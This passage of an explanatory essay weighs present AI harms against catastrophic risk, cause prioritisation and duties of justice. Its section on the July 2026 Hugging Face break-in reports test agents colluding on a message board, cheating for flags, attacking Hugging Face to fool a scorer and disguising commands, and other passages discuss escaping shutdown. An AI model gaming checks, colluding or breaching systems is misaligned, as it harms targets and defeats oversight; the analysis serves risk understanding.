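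These paths are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how much any of them raises the risk. They tentatively judged rivalry between states to be especially important because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. AI surveillance seemed less concerning to them because it affects only the risk of permanent repression.

That ranking suggests that the two concerns don't always coincide. Surveillance is among the worst present harms for a persecuted minority, yet it comes near the bottom of a list ordered by contribution to existential risk. Biased hiring software might not be on the list at all, although it can deprive someone of a career.

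### Misinformation as a test case

Researchers have studied the path from misinformation to disaster more closely than the others. It has four steps:

1. AI systems write or promote false or slanted material, and many people see it.
2. People come to believe false things, or stop believing true ones.
3. In a crisis, fewer people follow good advice, and politicians find it harder to act.
4. A pandemic or conflict that a better-informed public would have helped contain gets out of hand.

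AI can change the minds of people who talk to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot could move opposing voters by about 10 points out of 100 before elections in Canada and Poland. The largest shift in their American experiment was about 4 points.

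Chatbots can also spread falsehoods. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory changed people's beliefs roughly as much as one arguing against it. But the effect shrank greatly when the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information, and a later conversation could correct the false belief.

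People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which few voters do at a campaign's request. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have such a conversation and moved each by 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would leave 0.08 points. That could matter in a very close election, but the opposing campaign can use chatbots too.

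Studies outside the laboratory have mostly found small effects. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) concluded that most people see little false material, and that most of it is seen by a small fringe who often seek it out. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and judged that fears of mass manipulation were overblown. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 American election. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Political advertisements aren't the same as misinformation, but the result shows how hard it is to change votes through a social media feed.

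AI might also damage judgement by giving people an excuse to reject the truth. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which politicians regained some support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation. This mostly failed when there was a video, but it may work better as convincing fake videos become common.

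Bad information can weaken the response to a crisis. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) estimated how Facebook posts affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered it by only about 0.05 percentage points per user, because few people saw them. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubt lowered it by about 2.3 points. Many of these were accurate stories from ordinary news outlets, such as one about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. A perfect filter for falsehoods would therefore have left most of the damage in place. The United States had over 2,000 measles cases in 2025, its most in over three decades, mainly among people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. But vaccination rates had started falling before chatbots became popular, so AI can't be the main cause.

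The argument that AI misinformation could lead to a catastrophe such as a badly handled pandemic is weakest at the step from the misinformation existing to a large change in what the public believes. Researchers have looked for that change and mostly found little. The argument for an existential catastrophe requires a further, even weaker step, from a poor response to permanent collapse, for which there is almost no evidence.

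The link to public belief could become much stronger. Campaigns now struggle to get voters to talk to their chatbots, but people already ask chatbots about news, health and politics for their own reasons. If most people came to rely on a few assistants, a company or government that controlled them would already have an audience.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Misinformation may contribute a little to a catastrophe through a long chain of events. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a present harm that also gave direct evidence about how people could lose control of AI.

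The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading text written by the agents, which are running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a store of software packages that wasn't designed to keep users apart. On 8 July one agent started a message board there. Roughly 1,200 agents joined it and sent more than 70,000 messages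 and files in under a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get the flag. They therefore tried to trick the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

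Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to computer systems. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and advised users to replace their access keys. It found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI said four other services were affected, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

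The agents' behaviour was more alarming than the damage. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents ran one command and made it look as though they had run another, though they did this only in small tests.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents will soon be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control of the company.

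That percentage is a personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of wanting lasting power. Cotra herself says they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and OpenAI could redact the investigators' report. Still, the incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate, without being told to, to defeat the system meant to check them.

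Melanie Mitchell's criticism of OpenAI's poor security is compatible with the view that the agents were dangerous, since both could be true. Concerns about present harm and catastrophic risk overlap almost completely in this case, because the same failure caused the harm and exposed the larger danger.

### Whether correcting human failings would be enough

Some people go further and conclude that if society deals with familiar problems, it hardly needs to study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues examined two versions of this view.

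The argument from human frailty starts from the claim that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. On this view, we can reduce the risk by correcting these failings, which we already have other reasons to do, so we don't need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

The Hugging Face incident seems to fit this argument well, because people set impossible tasks, reduced the safeguards and let supposedly separate agents share a package store. But these mistakes are easier to recognise now than they were in June. To see that the store was dangerous, an engineer would have had to imagine agents using it to organise, the kind of scenario the argument treats as a low priority. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that people may have to study doomsday scenarios to learn which human failings matter most.

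They also deny that someone must be at fault for every disaster. Several research groups might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination. A defender could count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing, but if every failure of foresight counts, the argument reduces to the claim that people could prevent disasters if they made no mistakes. That claim is true of almost any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

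Human failings are easier to correct when people can learn from accidents. Airlines, for example, have become very safe partly by investigating crashes and changing their procedures. But people might not get the chance to learn from the first disaster caused by a superintelligence. So although competent management and honest regulation would prevent many AI disasters, research on AI takeover is still needed.

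### Whether people would notice in time

The checkpoints argument is that people would have several chances to stop AI before it caused extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us alive because AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people could halt automation at any stage before that. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons. If an AI tried to manipulate people into helping it, the best protection would be defences against today's scams and misinformation. The paper concludes that work on present problems "may very well prevent the improbable", meaning extinction.

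Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a simpler version of the argument in 2016. He asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, though mainly through misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues replied that checkpoints would probably fail after a superintelligence arrived, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply partly follows from defining a superintelligence as something that outperforms people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. It applies less to the weaker systems that would come first, because an off switch might work well against them.

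They had more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. But stopping there would require people to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, and rival companies and governments to agree to stop. AI models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

The July incident gives a rough idea of how quickly people notice when agents misbehave. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents started the message board and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. People contained the damage, so the checkpoint was of some use. But these agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and agents trying to fool people might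 have stayed hidden longer.

People may have chances to prevent a catastrophe, as the checkpoints argument shows, but they may not take them. They are more likely to do so if someone has worked out the warning signs in advance, which takes research on future systems as well as present ones.

### Where the remedies conflict

Even when two problems have a common cause, the remedy for one can make the other worse. Restricting powerful models is an example. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can reliably recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. This is a reason to keep the most capable models inside a few well-guarded companies, but doing so would give those companies more power over everyone else. Richards and colleagues warned that limits on open release could interfere with rules meant to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

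Hugging Face ran into a similar problem while responding to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration over such blocks led more than 40 companies and other organisations to form an alliance for open security tools. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Letting verified security teams use less restricted versions might solve much of the problem, but someone would have to decide which teams to verify.

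Monitoring can threaten privacy. To catch a person who is using a chatbot to design a virus, a company may have to scan the conversations of millions who are asking about their health or their marriages. If a government can demand those records, a measure meant to prevent one catastrophe strengthens the surveillance that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count as a risk factor for another. The threat to privacy depends heavily on what is monitored. Reading the messages of test agents inside OpenAI invades hardly anyone's privacy, and inspecting data centres reveals much less about ordinary people than reading their chats does.

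Safety training has relied on badly paid workers. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had built a filter for toxic text with the help of Kenyan workers, who took home less than $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI paid the contractor that employed them $12.50 an hour, so the filter did not require such low wages. Better pay, shorter shifts and counselling would have removed much of the injustice at a modest cost. Companies can also have AI do more of the labelling, which spares workers but leaves fewer people checking what the model learns.

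Measures against misinformation can also backfire. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checking, media literacy advice and similar methods in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These methods made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. The added scepticism could make people less likely to follow sound advice in the next pandemic.

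### What a partial overlap implies

If a present harm contributes only part of a catastrophic risk, work on that harm deserves credit for reducing only that part. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of a pandemic from which humanity never recovers, and that AI misinformation accounts for a twentieth of that risk. A project that eliminated 1% of the misinformation would reduce the risk by about 1 in 2 million. A project that cut the whole pandemic risk by 1%, by improving the detection of new viruses, would reduce it by 1 in 100,000, or 20 times as much. The misinformation project might still be better if it also did a lot of good in years without a pandemic.

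A campaigner against biased hiring software doesn't need to call it an existential threat. Its link to existential risk is weak, and the case for helping someone who unfairly lost out on a job doesn't depend on that link. Likewise, a safety researcher can't assume that a method for controlling superintelligence will make today's hiring software fairer.

Legislators should also be wary of treating one remedy as a substitute for another. Requiring companies to isolate AI agents during dangerous tests would protect both present and future victims. A rule that lets only three licensed companies build advanced models might reduce the risk of takeover but increase those companies' power, so it would also need strong public oversight and competition rules.

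## Comparing causes by how much good an extra effort does

Work on one problem often does little for another, so anyone with limited money or time has to choose. One way is to ask where the next dollar or hour would do the most good, counting everyone's welfare equally. People can use this approach to compare fighting malaria with preventing human extinction, but only if they can estimate what the next dollar or hour would achieve for each.

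### From a drowning child to a ranking of causes

In November 1971, people were dying in East Bengal from lack of food, shelter and medical care. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that rich countries could prevent most of this suffering and were wrong not to. He held that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thought that distance makes no moral difference, so the same reasoning applies to a child starving on another continent. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay helped inspire the modern effective giving movement.

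Under the principle, people should help, but deciding whom to help first takes a further step. If a donor can save either one stranger or three others for the same money, choosing the one means two more people die. So she should look for the donation that prevents the most harm.

Critics say the principle demands too much of donors, or that it ignores what justice requires when someone caused the harm. Both objections affect how much weight people should give the ranking in their decisions, but donors still need a way to work out the ranking.

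### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually estimate the value of marginal effort by multiplying three quantities:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that would come from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

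Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and the world spends $1 billion on it. Another kills 100,000 and the world spends $20 million on it. For both, assume that 1% more spending prevents 0.1% of the deaths. An extra $1 million raises spending on the common disease by 0.1%, which saves 100 people. The same sum raises spending on the rare disease by 5%, which saves 500. The extra money is better spent on the rare disease because it has received so little funding that cheap, obvious measures are still available.

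The three quantities can be hard to separate. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, which also makes it less tractable. The ranking also changes as funding grows. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, counted only one major foundation with a key focus on advanced AI, and it spent under $30 million a year on the subject. By 2025 the same funder was offering about $40 million in a single call for research. Greaves and MacAskill called neglectedness "crucial" to their argument and weren't sure the argument would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to protecting the far future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also observe that the standard case concerns the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. That case supports spending more now but gives little guidance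 on how much would be enough.

### A comparison that counts only people alive today

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates the average cost of saving a life through programmes GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024. It was $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. The lowest figure is the benchmark for other causes. At $3,500 per life, $1 million saves about 286 people, though the next million might save somewhat more or fewer.

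There are about 8.2 billion people alive. If a donor gave the $1 million to work on AI risk instead, it would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by

286 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 29 million

That is a very small change, but nobody knows whether $1 million would achieve it. Assume that $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that each million does a thousandth of the work. Then $1 million saves

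8.2 billion × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 8,200 expected lives

These 8,200 people are about 29 times as many as the supplements would save, and all of them already exist. So a donor can put AI risk first without being a longtermist.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. It would be right if, for instance, AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction and $1 billion removed a hundredth of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes, but they combine this with a deliberately cautious 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century. On their figures, $1 million spent on AI risk saves 82 people now alive, and the same amount spent on supplements saves more than three times as many. If they are right about the 1%, spending on AI risk saves more people than the supplements for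 anyone who puts the chance of extinction above about 0.35%.

Researchers can test mosquito nets by comparing villages that received them with villages that didn't, but they can't compare a world that funded AI safety with one that didn't. If humanity survives, nobody will know which grant, if any, was responsible. A grant could also do harm, for example by funding a safety technique that makes a model easier to sell and so speeds up a race between companies. If $1 billion is as likely to raise the risk by 0.1 points as to lower it by that much, the expected benefit is zero. For the money to do more expected good than the supplements, the donor has to be at least 52% sure that it will help rather than harm. That threshold isn't high, but meeting it requires some evidence about the particular project.

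Counting lives rather than years of life also slightly favours AI, because the GiveWell programmes mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Counting years might cut the figure for AI by a quarter or a third, which matters only if the two options are already close.

The method is harder to apply to injustices that don't kill. To compare a campaign against torture with vitamin A supplements, someone has to estimate how many people the campaign would protect and decide how bad torture is relative to death. People often skip this work because there is no agreed way to do it, so a campaign's absence from the ranking isn't evidence that it does less good.

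### Adding future people

The numbers become much larger if we count future people. In 2013 Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years. With lifespans of a century, that makes 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Harris recounts in *Summary: High risk, low reward* that some people conclude that making extinction slightly less likely matters much more than tackling poverty or racial injustice.

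Greaves and MacAskill developed this into a careful argument for strong longtermism. It has five main premises:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Spending today can predictably improve the far future.
3. We should compare options by their expected value.
4. What we should value is total welfare, including the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist.
5. When the stakes are very high, the cost to us is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it, we ought to choose one of the best options.

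They use three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 100 trillion (10¹⁴), assumes humanity lasts about a million years on Earth, as a mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds exist. The table shows what they think $100 would achieve, in expected lives.

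| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, work on AI is the only work on the three risks that does more good than providing mosquito nets for the same effort. The evidence for AI is also the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist on how much AI safety work reduces the risk. Their AI figures are based on surveys and their own judgement, rather than on physical counts like those of objects in the sky used for the asteroid figures.

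Philosophers have challenged all five premises, and the contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) include both supporters and critics.

### Whether the future is really so large

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but still finds published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk far too high. He objects that they assume humanity will last for ages once it survives the current danger, even though surviving a pandemic this century wouldn't protect anyone from a war in the next.

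Many longtermists put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 15–20% this century. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, the expected number of centuries gained by preventing a certain extinction now, counting this one, would be

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

At ten billion lives per century, that is 50 billion lives, or 2,000 times fewer than the lowest estimate in the table. If the risk were 1% per century, it would be a trillion lives. So someone who thinks the coming centuries are more dangerous should expect preventing one disaster to do less good.

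If 50 billion lives are at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions imply that spending $1 million on AI saves about 500 lives in expectation. Spending the same amount on vitamin A supplements saves 286. Counting future people would therefore favor spending on AI here, but it wouldn't make other causes negligible.

Thorstad also reworked a well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to prevent biological catastrophes. One of its methods put the cost at $18–50 per year of life saved. He assumed a 20% total risk per century and counted only the reduction in risk this century, because people today probably can't do much about risks in the distant future. These changes raised the cost to $35,000–100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health programmes.

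His remaining criticism concerns longtermists' frequent assumption that there will be at least ten billion lives per century. Birth rates have fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and populations shrink when the rate stays below two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Nobody can predict family sizes a thousand years ahead, so this projection could be badly wrong. But assuming that the population will stay at ten billion is also a prediction, and recent trends don't support it.

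Longtermists usually reply with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that later centuries will be far safer. If so, surviving this century would secure a very long future, and the estimated value of reducing extinction risk now would again be enormous. Later centuries might be safer because well-controlled AI could help prevent disasters, or because people spread over many planets would be harder to wipe out. Both are possible, but a longtermist who relies on them has to defend a forecast about all later centuries as well as this one. Thorstad's models cover only extinction, so they don't address a future in which many people live under a terrible regime for a very long time.

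### Whether anyone can steer it

Although the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace, Greaves and MacAskill argue that a few outcomes last. Extinction is permanent, and a dictator who controlled a superintelligence might be able to prevent every rebellion and leave the system in charge after his death. Making a better lasting outcome slightly more likely would therefore matter for as long as that outcome lasted.

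Critics reply that we are clueless about such distant effects. A trip to the shops may change who meets, and therefore who is born centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill think this kind of cluelessness is harmless because the unknown good and bad effects are equally likely and cancel out.

Greaves and MacAskill themselves give a more worrying example. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably never have thought of supporting science. They reply that we can only act on the considerations we know about, and that unknown ones don't make it irrational to use our best estimates. They add that a society can pay for research into what would help, or save its money until it knows more.

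This is a reasonable defence of using estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. Donors have reason to be cautious, because a person who helped to fund a safety-minded AI laboratory ten years ago may have helped to start the race she feared. Greaves and MacAskill also show how much the result depends on the assumptions. With 100 trillion future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and a $1 billion programme that removes 0.001% of that chance, $100 saves only 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would if spent on mosquito nets. They consider these assumptions unreasonably pessimistic, but accept that others disagree.

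### Tiny probabilities of vast benefits

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, so it looks a thousand times better. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call it fanaticism to accept such gambles however small the probability, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

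The first of their two replies is that rejecting fanaticism also has strange results. A long series of gambles can start with a guaranteed benefit, with each step lowering the probability very slightly and making the prize far larger. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the last gamble has almost no chance of succeeding. Anyone who refuses the last gamble but accepts that "better than" carries over from one step to the next must say that at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for a minute drop in probability.

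The other is that the probabilities aren't so small. They think $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against less likely dangers. This argument works well for a government. For a person who gives $10,000, the same assumptions imply a chance of one in ten billion, and few everyday precautions protect against anything so unlikely. One might answer that a donor, like a voter, contributes to a joint effort and should judge it as a whole, but the supplements are also a joint effort, and $10,000 given to them will probably save two or three children.

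### Whether missing people are a loss

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity died out, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so their absence would not be worse for anyone. In *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Thornley describes such views as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives".

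Extinction would still kill everyone alive, so the comparison that counts only living people doesn't change. But the trillions of future lives in the table no longer count. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could determine how well future people live, not just whether they exist. If billions will be born whatever we do, preventing a permanent dictatorship is good for them. On stricter person-affecting views, even this doesn't count, because different policies lead to different people being born, so no particular person is better off. Greaves and MacAskill find that implausible. Applied consistently, the stricter views would also mean that slowing climate change wouldn't benefit people in the 2200s, since climate policy changes who will be born.

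### From what is best to what we ought to do

An outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill connect better outcomes to duties with their last premise, which they note is very similar to Singer's principle. The premise allows for moral rules, so it doesn't justify atrocities for the sake of the future.

The philosopher Karri Heikkinen objects that strong longtermism conflicts with views on which small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. A gift to AI safety lowers each person's chance of dying by a tiny amount, while a gift of supplements can save a particular child's life. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such a view would also excuse a citizen from voting or from fighting in a just war, since one citizen also adds very little to each other person's safety. They concede that the voter usually isn't giving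 up a chance to save identified people. That difference matters here because some of the people competing for a donor's money can be identified, such as a prisoner whom the police are beating.

### What experts say about the inputs

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to rate present and catastrophic AI risks on one scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion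 in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no new measures.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
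| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information has nearly the same average severity as dangerous capabilities because the experts expected it to do a lot of moderate damage, even though they thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, about the same as for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%). So these experts did not think one danger far exceeded all the others.

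But the scale does not separate extinction from smaller catastrophes, the distinction that matters most to the argument about extinction. A fraud wave that cost $150 billion and the death of every human being would both count as catastrophic, though extinction would kill 8,200 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths. If even a small part of the 21.5% represents extinction, dangerous capabilities could be far worse than false information, even though their averages are nearly equal.

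There are other reasons for caution. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated only risks in their own specialities, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, though their definition required about 800 million deaths rather than one million. The experts also read each other's reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

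In their 2024 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction more directly, and over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander reports that 72% also wanted AI safety research to get more priority. The researchers know how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how governments and companies will behave, and none of them has seen a forecast of extinction come true or fail. Their answers are a better reason to take the danger seriously than to put its probability at 10% instead of 2%.

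A donor can still check whether the disagreement would change her decision. The next table shows how many living people $1 million would save in expectation under four estimates of the risk, compared with 286 for vitamin A supplements. The estimates are the survey's 10%, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1%, and two figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI experts there gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

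| Chance of extinction from AI | If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,200 | 820 |
| 3% | 2,460 | 246 |
| 0.38% | 312 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 82 | 8 |

The 10% row somewhat favors work on AI risk, since people could lose power permanently without dying. The tournament forecasts were made before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2026, so the same forecasters might well give higher figures now.

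The share of the risk that $1 billion would remove matters as much as the size of the risk, but there is far less evidence about it. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. The 72% who wanted safety research to get more priority presumably thought it would help, but they weren't comparing its benefits with those of vitamin A supplements. A donor who wants to improve on these tables would therefore learn more from studying what particular AI safety projects have achieved than from another survey about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

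## Duties of justice to people who are being harmed now

Suppose a man owes his cleaner $500 in wages. He has read that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,500, so he sends the $500 to a net charity and tells her that it will do more good there. He may be right about the nets, but the money wasn't his to give away, because she has a claim on it that the charity doesn't have.

Many people who object to present AI harms reason similarly. If police jail an innocent man because software mistook his face for someone else's, his suffering is tiny compared with the harm from malaria or extinction. But on this view, whoever is wronging him ought to stop and make amends, even if they could do more good elsewhere.

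### Duties to help and duties not to wrong

A duty of beneficence is a duty to help people, whoever caused their trouble. A duty of justice is a duty to give people what they have a right to, which includes not wronging them and repairing wrongs already done. Someone who gives to a malaria charity and not to a cancer charity hasn't wronged the cancer patients. But if a man owes his cleaner wages, she can demand them, and his generosity to other people doesn't reduce his debt to her.

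In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, invented obstetric forceps, then kept them secret for generations to protect their business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use this story in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to ask who has a claim on advanced technology. They argue from beneficence that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, so the family should have shared the forceps. They also argue from justice that the people who go without such technology have a claim of their own. For example, companies that profit from unfair rules of world trade may have a special duty to help correct the results. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think human rights include claims to food and health care, so some duties to help are duties of justice too.

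Many people think the duty not to wrong others takes priority over the duty to help them. Pushing a child into a pond seems worse than failing to pull one out, though the child drowns either way. A person can also avoid pushing anyone into a pond, but can't rescue everyone who needs help.

Few people think this priority is absolute. If the man's $500 were the only way to stop an epidemic, even the cleaner might agree that he should send it and pay her late. So justice probably adds a lot of weight to a claim without always overriding other claims. How much weight it adds is a hard question with no agreed answer.

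### Harm done through institutions

It may seem that people in rich countries owe the global poor only beneficence, since they didn't cause the poverty. The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks they did help to cause it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have a duty not to harm others unduly.
2. People harm others if they impose rules that foreseeably leave them without basic necessities, when better rules are available.
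3. Governments of rich countries impose such rules on trade, lending and patents.
4. Citizens of those countries uphold their governments and benefit from the rules.
5. So those citizens are harming the global poor, and they ought to reform the rules or make up for the damage.

Gilabert (2005) explains in *The duty to eradicate global poverty* that this makes ending severe poverty a demand of justice. Cruft (2005) adds in *Human Rights and Positive Duties* that it makes ending this poverty as urgent as a killer's obligation to stop killing.

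The second and third steps are the most controversial. Critics reply that much poverty results from bad government at home, or from many separate decisions for which nobody is to blame. According to Yuan, in *Global Justice*, Pogge accepts that domestic causes matter but thinks international ones heavily influence them. For instance, a dictator can get rich from his country's oil partly because other countries recognise his right to sell it. Pogge's argument also depends on what the present rules are compared with. A poor farmer may be better off than she would be with no world trade but worse off than she would be under fair rules, and the argument works only if being worse off than under fair rules counts as being harmed.

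Pogge mostly recommends political reform, which is slow. Many rich countries promised to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but the actual figure in 2020 was 0.33%. Yuan therefore adapts Pogge's principles for individual donors. Other things being equal, donors should prevent greater harms before lesser ones, protect those who would otherwise suffer most, protect more people rather than fewer, and choose cheaper projects. Singer's followers could accept nearly all of this, so they and Pogge's followers may often give to the same malaria charity.

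Yuan's two additions matter more. Donors should protect people from what those people themselves consider harmful, and they should redress any distinct wrongs they had a part in. Someone who made money from a surveillance company would therefore owe something to the people it helped persecute, even if donating bed nets would save more lives.

Yuan also concludes that donors should prioritize existing and near-term suffering over the remote future. This doesn't clearly make AI catastrophe a lower priority, because some experts think an AI takeover could happen within a few years, and people who fund or build advanced AI would have contributed to it.

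### Young's social connection model

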